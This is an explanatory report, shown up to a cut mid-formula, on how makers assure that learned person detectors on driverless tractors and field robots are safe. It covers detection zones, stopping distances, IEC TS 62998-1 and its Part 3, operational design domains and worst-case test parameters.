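# Safety assurance of learned object detection in autonomous agricultural machines: simulation, digital twins and worst-case testing

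## Why detecting people is a safety function in a driverless field machine

An autonomous agricultural machine is a tractor, sprayer, harvester or smaller robot that works a field with no driver on board. Satellite positioning keeps it on a planned route, while cameras, radar or lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) scan its surroundings for people, animals and obstacles. Increasingly, the software that interprets those signals is a learned detector, a model (usually a neural network) that engineers train on example data instead of writing rules for what a person looks like. Before such a machine can work unattended, its maker has to show that the detector finds people reliably enough to keep them from harm, a task called safety assurance. The evidence comes from outdoor trials, simulation and digital twins, which are models of a particular machine or site that engineers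 update to match data from it.

On an ordinary tractor, the driver watches for people, looking round before pulling away or braking for a child at the edge of the field. Nobody has ever had to specify how the driver does this in the tractor's drawings or software. Without a driver in the cab, the machine itself must establish that nobody is close enough to get hurt.

ISO 18497, the international design standard for highly automated farm machinery, defines a hazard zone, where the machine could injure someone, and a warning zone outside it. *Validation Scores to Evaluate the Detection Capability of Sensor Systems* (2024), a study from Osnabrück University of Applied Sciences and the sensor maker SICK, describes the required sequence. A person who enters the warning zone triggers an audible or visible alarm. If the person does not turn back, the machine must reach a safe state, usually a standstill,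 before they enter the hazard zone. Detection is a safety function because the person's protection depends directly on it.

Both zones move with the machine, so a person standing still can end up inside them. Implements also enlarge the zones. Miller (2025), in *Deere Offers New Autonomous Upgrades*, reports that the high-speed disks John Deere sells for autonomous tillage are up to 45 feet wide. At that width, moving steel extends almost 7 m to either side of the tractor's centreline. *Safety of highly automated, driverless mobile agricultural machinery* (2025), a position paper from KAN, the German commission for occupational safety and standardization, accordingly applies its criteria to the combination of tractor and implement as well as to the machine alone.

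### Machines at work and their accident record

A driverless machine depends more on its detector when the person supervising it is far away. Konya and Kikuchi (2024), in *Risk Analysis, Safety Assurance Requirements, and Safety Evaluation Test*, explain the Japanese agriculture ministry's automation levels. At level 2, the user stays in or near the field, watches the machine and stops it in an emergency. At level 3, the user supervises from a distance, and the machine has to recognise danger and stop by itself. Level 2 robot tractors entered full commercial use in Japan in 2018, but the review describes level 3 as still in research and development.

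In the United States, large tractors now work under remote supervision. Deere's current kit for tillage puts 16 cameras on the cab roof for a 360-degree view of the tractor and its tool. According to Miller, it fits 8R and 9R series tractors going back several model years, and the farmer can watch the camera images from home. Power Progress' *Sugar producer deploys autonomous tractor fleet* (2026) describes five Deere tractors, converted by Autonomous Solutions, that work Florida cane fields around the clock under one operator at a command station.

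The Californian company GUSS takes a more cautious approach with its orchard sprayer, which travels at about 2 miles per hour, according to Hampton (2025) in *CA to revisit ban on driverless tractors*. Lidar detects people and obstacles, bumpers shut off the engine and lock the brakes on contact, and the supervisor wears a vest that makes the machine pause when it is within 30 feet. One person in a pickup at the side of the field monitors up to eight sprayers. The bumpers and the vest work without the machine having to recognise a human shape, but passers-by will not be wearing the vest.

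A remote operator is a poor substitute for a driver watching the field. In TechRadar's *The rise of the autonomous farm*, a John Deere manager says that the operator receives a notification when the system identifies an obstacle. If the detector misses a person, the operator gets no notification and will notice only if they happen to be watching the right video at that moment.

It is hard to establish whether any of these machines has injured a bystander. A committee advising California's workplace safety board found almost no hard data on injuries involving autonomous tractors, in the state or abroad, mainly because, according to the farm-policy news service Agri-Pulse, accident reporting systems do not distinguish them from conventional tractors. Shutske, an agricultural engineer at the University of Wisconsin-Madison who presented to the committee, noted that data collection had only recently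 changed to include incidents with farm robots. Headlines can also mislead. SafetyNow's *Driverless Tractor Safety Fatality File* reproduces a news item about a Kansas man killed by a "driverless tractor", but the machine was an Allis-Chalmers 190, a conventional model from the 1960s that was apparently moving with nobody in the seat.

There seem to be no publicly documented injuries caused by an autonomous field machine failing to detect a person. This is weak evidence of safety, because some of the operating experience comes from fields with no people in them. California permits driverless tractors only where no workers are present. Agri-Pulse reported that critics there discounted a long trial of Monarch's electric tractors for the same reason.

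Konya and Kikuchi report near misses during Japanese development trials. A robot tractor steered inadequately, because of a program error or something similar, and almost left the field while turning at the end of a row. In another trial, a robot combine harvester set off too soon behind the one it was following. Both were control faults, and a detector would have been the last protection for anyone in the way. Someone could well have been there, because the researchers listed people walking on nearby farm roads as a risk in the trials of all three machine types (tractors, rice transplanters and combines).

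### From sensor signal to standstill

A driverless tractor must complete several steps before it stops for a person who steps out of a hedge. A camera sends an image to a neural network, which scores each region of the image for each kind of object it has been trained to find. If the score for "person" exceeds a threshold set by the developers, the software reports a detection and then estimates the person's distance. *Deere unveils autonomous tractor* (Trade Farm Machinery, 2022) describes the 2022 Deere 8R, which used six pairs of stereo cameras to calculate distance from the offset between two views of an object. Many systems also wait for a second or third image to confirm the first. The controller then compares the person's position with the zones and commands the brakes, which need a moment to build up force.

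The network is the step that engineers cannot inspect in the usual way. To train it, developers collect many images and mark the people in each. The network starts with arbitrary internal numbers, called weights, so its first outputs are useless. A training program compares each output with the marks, calculates which small change to each weight would have reduced the error, makes those changes and moves on to the next images. After many rounds, the outputs agree well with the marks, and developers then test the network on images they kept out of training.

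The finished program consists of generic multiplications and additions, and would look much the same if the network had been trained to find weeds. Everything specific to people is in the weights, often millions of them, and no single weight stands for "head" or "kneeling". A reviewer cannot look up the line that handles objects below a certain height, as in a conventional program, because a trained network has no such line. If the training images contained few children half hidden by maize, a reviewer could not see that gap in the code, and developers could find out how the network responds only by testing it on such cases.

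How early the detection must come is a matter of simple mechanics. Suppose a tractor travels at 25 km/h, which is 6.94 m/s, that one second passes between the person's appearance and the start of braking, and that the tractor then slows at a constant 3 m/s². The distance it covers is

d = v·t + v²/(2a) = 6.94 × 1 + 6.94²/(2 × 3) ≈ 6.9 m + 8.0 m ≈ 15 m.

The person must therefore come into view at least 15 m beyond the edge of the hazard zone, not counting any safety margin. Conditions can easily be worse than assumed. On a slippery surface that allows only half the deceleration, the total rises to 23 m. Someone walking towards the tractor at 1.5 m/s covers another 5 m in the 3.3 seconds it needs to stop. A system that evaluates three images per second and requires two in agreement may use up two thirds of the assumed one-second delay before it reports anything.

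Speed has the largest effect on stopping distance because it is squared in the braking term. Under the same assumptions, a sprayer moving at 2 miles per hour stops in about 1 m. According to The Robot Report, Monarch limited its tractors to 3 miles per hour in autonomous mode, with safeguards that act when a person is within 10 m. At that speed, the formula gives a stopping distance of 1.6 m. Slow machines can therefore use a detector that works only at short range. A tractor at 25 km/h must detect people farther away, where they fill less of the image and there is more dust and foliage in between.

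### When nothing has broken

Machine builders have long experience with one kind of danger in this chain, component failures such as a loose cable, a corrupted memory value or a stuck brake valve. Functional safety deals with such faults, and its main standards here are ISO 13849 for machinery in general and ISO 25119 for tractors and farm machines. Both grade the dependability of a safety function's control system from a to e. The grade is called the performance level (PL) in ISO 13849 and the agricultural performance level (AgPL) in ISO 25119. The designer determines the required level from how severe the injury could be, how often people are exposed and how well they could avoid the harm. Reaching a high level takes reliable parts, redundant channels and self-tests that find a fault before it becomes dangerous. At PL d, for instance, the average probability of a dangerous failure must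 be below one in a million per hour.

That figure does not include cases in which a system without faults fails to detect a person. For example, the camera lens may be clean, the processor may work correctly and the network may compute exactly what its weights specify, yet a worker kneeling in a dust cloud receives a score just below the detection threshold. Every self-test passes and the tractor keeps driving. This is a functional insufficiency, a limit of the system that causes harm without any component failing.

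Functional safety also covers systematic faults, including errors in software, but a software error is a departure from a specification, and nobody can write a complete specification of how a person looks to a camera in every crop and light. So a network can be built as intended and still be unable to detect a person in some situations. *Validation Scores to Evaluate the Detection Capability of Sensor Systems* explains the same gap by noting that classical functional safety prevents faults on the machine, whereas a person's approach, and the dust that hides it, are events outside the machine.

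Car makers met this problem earlier and address it with ISO 21448. The standard covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), meaning the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies and foreseeable misuse. Developers look for conditions that trigger wrong behaviour, such as low sun or a person in an unusual posture, then improve the system or restrict its use until the risk from known dangerous scenarios is acceptable. They also test widely enough to argue that few dangerous scenarios remain undiscovered. This search can never be complete, so a SOTIF argument is different in kind from a calculation of failure rates. Agriculture has no equivalent standard of its own, and the closest is IEC TS 62998-1, a specification for sensors that protect people.

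### What a field does to a detector

A factory can fence off a robot and train everyone who goes near it, but KAN's position paper notes that the danger zones of field machines are generally open to the public. Detection must therefore cover children and people with impaired abilities as well as workers. KAN also wants test dummies to represent adults and children in everyday clothing, standing, kneeling or lying down. It judges that current assistance systems, the optional aids that help a driver notice people nearby, do not reach the required safety level.

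A scanner fixed to a factory wall can treat any change in its field of view as an intruder, but a tractor's view changes constantly as it moves. If the tractor stopped for every new object, it would stop for every tree it could safely drive past. Crops also hide people partly or completely, and how much they hide varies from month to month. In orchards, branches limit where sensors can be mounted. Mobility Engineering's *CES 2025* reports that Deere mounts the sensor pods lower on its orchard tractor to keep them clear of the trees, and adds lidar to the cameras.

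Uneven ground tilts the machine and its sensors. If a laser scanner measures in a single level plane half a metre above the ground and the front of the machine pitches up by 3 degrees, the plane rises by about 0.8 m at a distance of 15 m. It then passes 1.3 m above the ground there, over the head of a small child.

Conditions also differ from task to task. Happich, Grever and Schöning (2025), in *Agricultural Industry Initiatives on Autonomy*, note that soil cultivation usually takes place with little or no vegetation, whereas harvesting has fundamentally different surroundings. They add that dry straw and soil produce dust, while damp conditions bring mud, droplets and fog. Good detection performance behind a plough in March is therefore little evidence of how the same detector will perform in standing wheat in July.

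### Misses and false alarms

Dust can cause opposite errors in different sensors. A laser scanner may raise a false alarm by registering the dust as an object and stopping the machine unnecessarily. A camera system may miss a person because it can't make out their shape through the dust. According to *Validation Scores to Evaluate the Detection Capability of Sensor Systems*, misses reduce a sensor's reliability, false alarms reduce its availability, and a sensor with very high reliability will probably have lower availability.

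A learned detector's threshold sets the balance between missing people and stopping unnecessarily. Suppose the network gives an empty dust cloud a score of 0.40 for "person" and gives a worker half hidden in a similar cloud 0.45. With the threshold at 0.5, the tractor ignores both, and at 0.3 it stops for both. A threshold of 0.42 would separate this pair but would fail on others. Reducing both errors at once requires a better signal or a better-trained network.

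Even a low rate of false alarms becomes a burden when the detector runs continuously. At three evaluations per second, a tractor working around the clock makes about 259,000 a day. If one in 10,000 caused a needless stop, each tractor would stop 26 times a day, and an operator supervising five tractors would have 130 stops a day, or one every 11 minutes. AgUpdate notes that an operator needs to check why a tractor has stopped, so each false alarm would need attention. Requiring a detection in several images before stopping has limited benefit, because a dust cloud that causes a false detection in one image is usually still there in the next, and waiting for more images lengthens the stopping distance.

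False alarms are also more visible to the owner than misses. Each false alarm takes working time out of a short season, while a tendency to miss people goes unnoticed as long as nobody is in the way, so a less sensitive machine seems to work better. This gives the owner a reason to lower the sensitivity, mask a sensor or switch the function off. How often this happens on farms is unknown, but an accident with an automated guided vehicle, a driverless transporter for industrial sites, shows how a software change can contribute to an injury. The Machine Record's *Employee Dislocates And Fractures Hip When Pinned By AGV* recounts that someone had changed the vehicle's software to open a previously excluded area. The vehicle then set down a pallet of tile where an employee was working and pinned her against another pallet, and the emergency stop that a colleague tried to press failed. The record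 gives no motive for the change. Developers who test a field machine's detector at one sensitivity have to expect that owners will keep that setting only if they can tolerate the false alarms.

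## How IEC TS 62998-1 turns detection into safety requirements

To test a detector for safety, a developer needs a written statement of which people the detector must find, where, in what conditions and how soon. IEC TS 62998-1 sets out a procedure for producing that statement. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published the specification in 2019 for sensors that protect people from machines.

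### Indoor sensors and the gap outdoors

Factories have long relied on an older series of standards, IEC 61496. A typical product is the light curtain, which stops a press when a hand interrupts a row of beams in front of it. The introduction to IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2019), the text of IEC TS 62998-1, describes the older series as clear but limited to particular sensor technologies, typical indoor industrial conditions, and adult body parts characterised by their geometry and reflectivity. The older series grades devices into types 2, 3 and 4. *Changes to IEC 61496 and EN 61496-1* (Stubenrauch and Sixt, 2014) explains that the series relates performance levels to these types because a performance level does not fully cover what a light curtain must be able to do.

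The series is still growing. A 2023 part for radar specifies a fixed list of tests, including detection capability, response time, position accuracy and interference from objects inside and outside the detection zone (Texas Instruments, 2025). The list can be fixed because the part covers a single technology.

Designers can use general standards such as ISO 13849 for sensors outside the series, but according to IEC these give too little guidance on whether a sensor will detect the specified object in certain environmental conditions. IEC TS 62998-1 fills this gap. It applies when a sensor protects people, functional safety standards treat it as part of the control system, and no product standard contains all the necessary provisions. A tractor camera with a learned person detector meets all three conditions, and IEC names agriculture as a possible application.

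Sensor makers pushed for the document. Kidman (2019), in *Out in all weathers*, writes that a committee initiated by companies including his employer, SICK, had worked on it since 2016, because manufacturers could not offer customers a certifiable safety sensor for outdoor use. *First outdoor safety laser scanner certified to IEC TS 62998* reports that SICK's outdoorScan3 was the first laser scanner with such a certificate. The certificate shows that the procedure works for a laser scanner, which relies on physics that engineers understand well, but it is not evidence about neural networks.

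TS stands for technical specification, a document IEC publishes when a subject is still developing technically or when its members cannot yet agree on a full standard. Two further parts have followed. IEC (2020) gives examples of applications and of combining sensors, and Part 3, IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2023), covers sensor technologies and algorithms.

### Architecture and performance classes

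IEC TS 62998-1 defines a safety-related sensor (SRS) as having at least one sensing unit, a processing unit, and an input/output unit that passes the result to the machine. On a tractor, these could be a camera, a computer that runs the neural network, and the connection to the tractor's safety controller. Two or more SRS that perform a safety function together form a safety-related sensor system (SRSS). *Validation Scores to Evaluate the Detection Capability of Sensor Systems* treats the whole SRS as a black box, so the same outdoor measurement works for a laser scanner or a neural network.

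Each SRS or SRSS has a performance class from A to F. *Autonomous Mobile Robots*, a SICK presentation (Nehrkorn and Glieden, 2019), shows how these classes correspond to the levels in functional safety standards. Two of those standards use safety integrity levels (SIL), which range from 1 to 4, with 4 the most demanding.

| SRS/SRSS class | ISO 13849 | IEC 62061 | IEC 61508 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | PL a | – | – |
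| B | PL b | – | – |
| C | PL c | SIL 1 | SIL 1 |
| D | PL d | SIL 2 | SIL 2 |
| E | PL e | SIL 3 | SIL 3 |
| F | – | – | SIL 4 |

Kidman gives the same values for class D and adds that the class has no link to type 3 of IEC 61496. The table in the presentation also has no row for the agricultural performance level (AgPL), and a note beside it leaves that link for the future. A designer who has derived an AgPL from ISO 25119 therefore cannot read the matching class from the table.

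A class also limits how often the sensor may be wrong. In a class B example, Nehrkorn and Glieden assume one demand per hour, a demand being an occasion on which someone needs the protection. They require a coverage probability above 1 − 10⁻⁵. This is the probability that the true value, such as the person's distance, lies within the stated uncertainty of the measurement, here 40 mm. The figure agrees with PL b, at which dangerous failures must stay below 10⁻⁵ per hour:

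10⁻⁵ per hour ÷ 1 demand per hour = 10⁻⁵ per demand.

By the same reasoning, class D would allow about one error in a million demands, since the limit at PL d is 10⁻⁶ per hour. To support that figure with 95% confidence by testing alone, a developer would need about 3 million independent encounters without an error. The maker of a laser scanner can avoid most of this work by measuring the noise in the signal and calculating how often the noise will hide an echo of known strength. Developers of neural networks have no comparable theory that links a few thousand test images to an error rate of one in a million.

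### Limits of use and the people to detect

As an example, a tractor pulls a disc harrow through wheat stubble at 12 km/h on a dry August day. A stereo camera faces forward from the cab roof, 3 m above the ground, and a neural network detects people in its images. When the wind blows from behind, the tractor's own dust drifts into the camera's view. The procedure begins with a risk assessment of the application, which in this example requires PL d and therefore class D.

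The manufacturer then states the limits of use. IEC's *Varnost strojev* (2026), the draft due to replace the specification, defines detection capability as the ability to detect within the limits the manufacturer specifies. Under this definition, if the camera misses someone in dust thicker than the stated limit, this does not count as a loss of detection capability. The person is in just as much danger, so a limit helps only if the tractor or its supervisor can recognise when conditions exceed it.

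Speed, daylight and stubble height are easy to state and measure. Dust is harder because its limit must be expressed as something the tractor can measure while it works, such as the distance at which a dark target disappears from view. The network also has limits that nobody chose. For example, if every training image shows dry, pale stubble, then stubble darkened by a thunderstorm is outside those limits.

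The next task is to define the objects, which IEC TS 62998-1 groups into classes, each described by physical properties with upper and lower limits. An annex gives the body height, chest depth and head size of children. IEC notes that in public places the sensor may also have to detect equipment such as wheelchairs and walking sticks.

For cameras, Part 3 adds the reflectance of clothing, which is the share of light that a surface scatters back. A class D sensor that uses visible light to detect a whole clothed person must handle reflectances from 3% to 90%, while for class A the range starts at 5%. IEC drew on studies of what people wear in public and proposes these values for industrial manufacturing, so a maker of farm machinery should check them against local workwear. Part 3 calls for other values where a risk analysis identifies unusually dark or retroreflective clothing.

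These limits suit a laser scanner well. Darker clothing returns a weaker echo, so a scanner that detects a target with 2% reflectance will almost certainly detect one with 20% at the same distance. No such rule holds for a network. A man in black overalls stands out against pale stubble, while a man in a straw-coloured shirt may blend into it, even though his shirt is well inside the permitted range. Clothing, background, posture and light together determine how hard a person is for the network to find, so neither extreme of any single property is reliably the worst case.

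The description of the object is incomplete for the same reason. A height, a width and a reflectance are enough to build a test cylinder for a scanner, but they do not describe what a network responds to in a picture of someone bending over a hose with their back to the tractor. The maker can list postures and activities, but cannot show that the list contains every one that matters.

### Sensing zones

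The sensing zone is the whole area in which the sensor detects objects. Within it, the designer defines a safety-related zone, where detection protects people. The designer may also define an automation-related zone, where detection helps the tractor do its work, for example by steering round a straw bale.

With the one-second delay and the braking rate assumed earlier, a tractor at 12 km/h needs 5.2 m to stop. The safety-related zone must therefore extend at least that far beyond the hazard zone. If the hazard zone reaches 5 m ahead of the camera, the network has to detect people about 10 m away.

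An engineer draws the boundary of this zone for a laser scanner in the configuration software. A network has no such boundary, because its probability of finding a person falls gradually with distance and depends on posture. A child lying in 25 cm stubble 10 m away is visible only through the gaps, because the camera's line of sight passes through 0.8 m of stubble before it reaches the ground, while the same stubble barely reaches a standing adult's shins. The network's zone may therefore be much larger for standing adults than for children lying down, and the maker has to claim the smaller one.

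### Dust and other influences

The specification requires the maker to list the environmental influences on the sensor, set limits for them and show, by analysis or tests, that the safety function still works within those limits. The maker has to rule out a failure to danger, in which the sensor does not perform its safety function within the stated response time. The IEC sets limits on how often environmental interference may cause such a failure.

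Nehrkorn and Glieden give an example list of outdoor conditions that includes temperatures from −40 to +40 °C, rainfall of 6 mm per minute, solar radiation of 1,120 W/m², vibration and insects. The list gives no values for fog, snow or icing, only an instruction to consider them and validate the sensor in field tests.

The value given for dust, 3 mg per square metre per hour, is the rate at which dust settles on a surface. It indicates how quickly the lens gets dirty, but not how far the camera can see through the cloud the harrow raises. The safety of a person in front of the tractor depends on that visibility, so a camera could pass a test at this value and still be unable to see the person through the dust in the field.

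Even with a better measure of dust, the maker would face a larger problem, because nobody can list every influence on a neural network. Engineers can derive such a list for a laser scanner from the way it works. Influences can weaken the pulse, scatter it, cover the window or add stray light. But a neural network can respond to any pattern in the image, including the moving edge of the tractor's shadow, a spider's web on the lens, or a combination of low sun and dust that are each harmless alone. The specification therefore leads to the same open-ended search as ISO 21448 does for cars.

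The camera's distance measurement needs its own analysis. A stereo camera measures distance by triangulation, for which IEC lists repeating structures and low contrast as effects to consider. Rows of stubble repeat, and dust lowers contrast. The software can match a stalk in the left image with its neighbour in the right one and miscalculate the distance to something among the rows. The tractor may then place a person outside the safety-related zone even though the network recognised them correctly.

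### What the machine receives, and when

The SRS can output a decision, such as "person in the zone", or a measurement, such as a distance of 8.2 m. It can send confidence information with either, such as the measurement's uncertainty or the probability that the decision is right. Algorithms that supply this information must stay within the probabilities that IEC TS 62998-1 sets for the class.

A network's confidence score is not necessarily a probability. Of the objects it scores at 0.9, perhaps only seven in ten are people. Developers can correct the scale with test images, but the correction holds only for conditions like those in the images, and a dust cloud may make it inaccurate. The problem is more serious when the network detects nobody, because it may have missed a person in the stubble. Object detectors usually score the things they find and discard the rest, so an empty result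 has no confidence value.

The maker has to state a maximum response time. Engineers can measure and bound the computing time, because a network of the usual kind performs nearly the same number of calculations on every image. But the number of images it needs before it first recognises a particular person varies. A person who moves in and out of dust may receive a high enough score in the first image, the fourth or none, and at three images per second the tractor travels 1.1 m between images. For a learned detector, the maker can therefore give only a probability of detection within a given time.

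### Combining sensors and validating the result

The requirements then feed into design. IEC calls for a design analysis and allows simulation, and a mandatory annex covers how to build and verify the models. In Part 3, IEC confirms that developers may also run type tests (tests of a representative sample of the product) as simulations.

Suppose the maker now adds a radar, because radar waves pass through dust better than light does. Fusing the two SRS into an SRSS means repeating nearly every earlier step. The integrator has to re-establish the limits of use, then the detection capability, sensing zones, dependability in the environment, safety-related information, performance class and response time, and has to repeat verification and validation for the combination.

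The rule for combining two sensors affects both missed detections and false alarms. If the tractor stops when either sensor detects a person, it misses fewer people but also stops for false alarms from either sensor. Requiring both sensors to detect the person reduces false alarms but increases misses. IEC TS 62998-1 also limits the class that two fused sensors can achieve.

Shared weaknesses limit the gain from combining sensors. Suppose that the camera and the radar each miss one person in 100. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same person in one case in 10,000. But if one person in 500 lies motionless in the stubble and both sensors miss everyone who does, the pair will miss at least one person in 500, which is 20 times as many. Part 3 warns that a radar that detects someone walking at 1 m/s while it is stationary may miss someone standing still when it moves at 1 m/s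 itself. A trial with a parked tractor and a walking volunteer therefore does not test the more important case, in which the tractor moves and the person stands still. If another neural network merges the raw data from camera and radar, the integrator also has to verify the effect of that network's training data.

For verification, Nehrkorn and Glieden say the maker can show either that no failure to danger occurs at all or that losses of detection stay below the limit for the class at a defined demand rate. Nobody can show that a learned detector never misses, so the maker has to meet the numerical limit, which implies millions of encounters. Validation then checks whether the finished system is suitable for its application. Finally, the maker states the limits and conditions in the information for use. The performance level or SIL also goes on the label, but the SRS/SRSS class must not,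 so a farmer who sees "PL d" has to check the manual to find out how much dust that rating allows for.

A long operating record cannot replace these tests. IEC TS 62998-1 expressly excludes "proven in use", the route by which IEC 61508 accepts past operation as evidence for a component. A tractor maker can use years of camera data to find hard cases, but the specification has no rule for converting accident-free hours into a performance class.

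### What Part 3 requires of trained models

IEC wrote Part 3 after the first assessments under the 2019 specification showed a need for more guidance on sensor technologies and algorithms. Part 3 distinguishes between algorithms that engineers derive from requirements and machine learning models, which developers build from training data. The same function can belong to either category. A detection threshold, for example, is a conventional algorithm if an engineer calculates it from a requirement and writes it into ordinary code, but it has to meet the rules for machine learning models if it comes from training data and forms part of such a model.

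Conventional algorithms must comply with functional safety standards at the stated level. For machine learning models, IEC offers a choice between those standards and standards for systems and software engineering, such as ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026 on assurance. IEC probably offers this choice because trained networks fit functional safety standards poorly. But the alternative standards contain no performance levels, so a developer who uses them still has to explain why the evidence is good enough for PL d.

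Part 3 also requires training data of "sufficient quality" and cites ISO/IEC 25012 as an example of a suitable standard. ISO/IEC 25012 is a general model of data quality, with criteria such as accuracy and consistency, and was not written specifically for images of farm workers. A set of 100,000 perfectly labelled images could meet most of the standard's criteria without containing one kneeling person in dust. IEC sets no minimum number of images, people or weather conditions.

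The manufacturer must also verify how the training data influence detection capability. Part 3 prescribes no method for this, but one could retrain the network without the dusty images and compare how many people each version misses. Part 3 is more specific about filters that suppress unwanted detections to keep the machine running. These filters must not cause a failure to danger, and developers must test them both at and within the limits of the objects' physical properties. Testing within the limits as well suits networks better than testing only at the limits, because a network may fail anywhere in the range.

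Manufacturers' duties continue after the sale. IEC warns that small changes in objects or surroundings can seriously affect detection yet go unnoticed. Manufacturers must define how to analyse such changes and check whether the training data already cover them. For example, if a farm replaces wheat with rapeseed, the tractor will work among thicker, taller stalks, and someone must decide whether the old evidence still applies. Part 3 does not cover networks that continue to learn in use.

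Whether Part 3 applies also depends on where the network runs, because it covers only algorithms inside the SRS or SRSS. If the camera sends plain images and the network runs in the tractor's safety controller, the network is out of scope, although IEC recognises that algorithms there can affect detection and suggests using Part 3's rules as a guideline. Two tractors with identical cameras and networks could therefore face different requirements if their networks run in different devices.

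### The 2026 draft

IEC is turning the specification into a full international standard, IEC 62998-1. It circulated the draft to its national committees on 6 February 2026, and voting closed on 1 May. The Slovenian standards catalogue lists September 2027 as the planned publication date of the European version. The draft can still change, and IEC warns against using it as a reference.

IEC lists six significant technical changes in the draft. The draft adds requirements on hazards from the sensors' own radiation and from security vulnerabilities. When determining the required class, manufacturers may also consider practical use, which covers both the use they intended and real situations at the user's site. Other changes clarify how surrounding objects influence detection and how the document relates to functional safety and product standards. The annex on simulation now covers models for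 every phase from design to maintenance. The draft also simplifies the scope by dropping the 2019 edition's further conditions, so it applies wherever sensors are to protect people.

Machine learning appears in neither the list of changes nor the table of contents. The models in the annex are simulation models and descriptions of the system, not trained networks. However, the draft makes Part 3 a normative reference, so some or all of Part 3's content becomes part of the standard's requirements. The rules on training data would then have more authority than they do now beside a technical specification. The developers of the camera in the stubble would still have to decide how many dusty images are enough and how to show that the network meets the error limit for class D.

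## Choosing the worst cases to test

The tractor with the disc harrow could meet a person in far more situations than its manufacturer can stage. Komesker and Meltebrink, in the proceedings *MOBILE MACHINES* (edited by Geimer, 2025), note that the machine's motion varies, different people approach it in different ways, and the surroundings constantly change. They conclude that, in theory, a manufacturer would have to supply evidence for infinitely many scenarios. The practical answer is to limit the conditions in which the machine may work and then test the cases within those limits that look hardest.

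### Writing down where the machine may work

A machine's operational design domain (ODD) is the stated set of conditions in which it is designed to operate. The term comes from automated driving, where an ODD might specify motorways, daylight and dry weather. Felske, Redenius and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain*, found that existing formats for describing ODDs could not describe a machine that changes its own surroundings. A cultivator turns stubble into bare soil, and a combine harvester cuts down crop that could have hidden a person. Their alternative, the Ag-ODD framework, comes from the machinery maker CLAAS and two German universities.

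An Ag-ODD sorts conditions into four categories. Scenery covers the field, soil and crop, and environment covers weather, light, radio reception and dust from the work. Dynamic objects are people, animals and vehicles that may move, and process covers the work itself. A process entry has a starting state, a trigger and an end state. For example, when the cutter bar reaches the crop, the crop's height changes from 70 cm to 20 cm.

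Two default rules keep the description short. Anything the developer does not mention is outside the ODD. If the developer does mention something, the ODD includes every variety of it unless a more detailed entry narrows it. For example, "tractors" includes all tractors, "green tractors" includes only green ones, and a further entry can limit those to less than 200 kW.

These rules have a large effect on testing. The word "humans" covers people of every age, posture and style of dress, so the maker has to show that the detector can find them all. Felske and colleagues therefore want test scenarios to vary skin tone, body size, clothing and behaviour. They also want some tests to go beyond the ODD's limits, to show how the machine behaves there.

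### Checking the description against scenarios

Developers can easily write an operational design domain (ODD) that allows situations they never considered. To catch these, Felske and colleagues compare the ODD with logical scenarios, which describe a situation in words but leave the exact values open. They build the scenarios from seven layers. Six come from PEGASUS, a German project on testing automated cars, and Felske and colleagues added the seventh, the process layer, for agriculture.

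| Layer | Content | Example from a cultivated field |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shape and state of the ground | A harvested, rectangular field |
| 2 | Infrastructure and fixed surroundings | Woodland along the edge |
| 3 | Temporary changes | A construction site beside the field |
| 4 | Objects | The tractor, a pedestrian, a cow |
| 5 | Environment | Dusk, fog, snow |
| 6 | Digital information | A planned route |
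| 7 | Process | Cultivation that turns stubble into worked soil |

Developers then compare the scenarios with the ODD. If the ODD allows conditions that no scenario covers, they write more scenarios. If a scenario crosses a limit of the ODD, they change the scenario or the limit, and they remove conditions that the machine cannot handle. After each change, they recheck the result against the machine's required functions, its capabilities and the risk assessment. They stop when they cannot think of another scenario that would change the ODD.

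The cultivation example starts with a tractor that works around the clock anywhere in Europe, in stubble up to 15 cm high, as long as there is no rain, snow or hail. It must detect people but no other objects. One scenario places it in the foothills of the Austrian Alps at dusk. The developers had not considered slopes, so they limit the ODD to slopes of up to 10%. In another scenario, a pedestrian crosses a snow-covered field, which shows that the ODD excluded snowfall but not snow on the ground.

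After considering two later scenarios, in Denmark and Poland, the developers decide that collecting data on every condition in Europe would be too complex, so they restrict the tractor to German fields and one particular implement. They also exclude visibility below 50 m because the Danish scenario includes dense fog.

In a hypothetical scenario from Felske and colleagues, a very tall person stands at the edge of the field, partly hidden by crop residue. The developers exclude people of 2 m or taller from the ODD because the detection software might classify them as trees. This exclusion is harder to accept than the other changes in the example, and it shows how an ODD can hide a safety problem. A farmer can keep a tractor off a steep slope, but a tall walker does not know about the height limit, and the tractor cannot enforce it without first recognising the walker as a person.

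The second example, a wheat harvest, handles people better. Its ODD initially allows people in the field only inside machines. The scenarios then introduce a pedestrian with a dog and a group of spectators, some with umbrellas. Since nobody can reliably keep such people away, the developers add people to the ODD, including those carrying objects. The same reasoning would put tall people back into the cultivation example, because an ODD can limit the land, the weather and the machine, but not who enters open farmland.

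The check can also miss situations that the developers don't think of. It can show that an ODD and a set of scenarios agree, but they can agree even if both omit a child asleep in the stubble. The check also doesn't involve running a detector. It produces a bounded list of situations, from which someone still has to select tests.

### Object, environment and sensor

Komesker and Meltebrink show how to get from a condition in the ODD to a test of a single sensor. The tractor as a whole must stop for a person even when its own dust obscures them. The maker must therefore monitor the hazard zone despite the dust, using a combination of sensors that covers the front, such as a radar and a laser scanner. Each sensor is then tested to find the dust level at which it can no longer detect a person within its set area. The machine maker knows what dust to expect and the sensor maker knows what disturbs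 the sensor, so they need a common way to describe the test.

*Validation Scores to Evaluate the Detection Capability of Sensor Systems* provides one. Its starting point is that nobody can predict the complete worst-case scenario outdoors. Instead, developers take a situation that the risk assessment has identified as dangerous and break it down into three lists of parameters:

- G describes the object to detect, such as its shape, speed and remission (its reflectance).
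- E describes the environmental interference, such as dust or vegetation.
- S describes the sensor, including its technology, its delay and the area it monitors.

A test result then applies to one combination of the three. A score for a person in dark clothing, in light dust, with a particular laser scanner does not directly measure performance with another scanner or in thicker dust. The study recommends holding as many parameters constant as possible, so that testers can identify what caused a change in the result. For weather, it adopts graded scales like the Beaufort scale for wind, so a tester can record "rain class 4" instead of "heavy rain".

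The worst-case parameter is the value of a property that should make detection hardest, and it depends on the sensor. In the study's example, a person stands in a crop behind dust or fog. The critical property is the person's shape for the camera, and shape and remission together for the laser scanner. A black overall is therefore a sensible test for the scanner, but a person whose outline is broken up by wheat stalks might be a better test for the camera, whatever the colour of their clothes.

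Physics explains why the scanner's worst case is comparatively easy to find. For a target wider than the laser beam, the strength of the returning signal is approximately

P = k·ρ·T²/r²,

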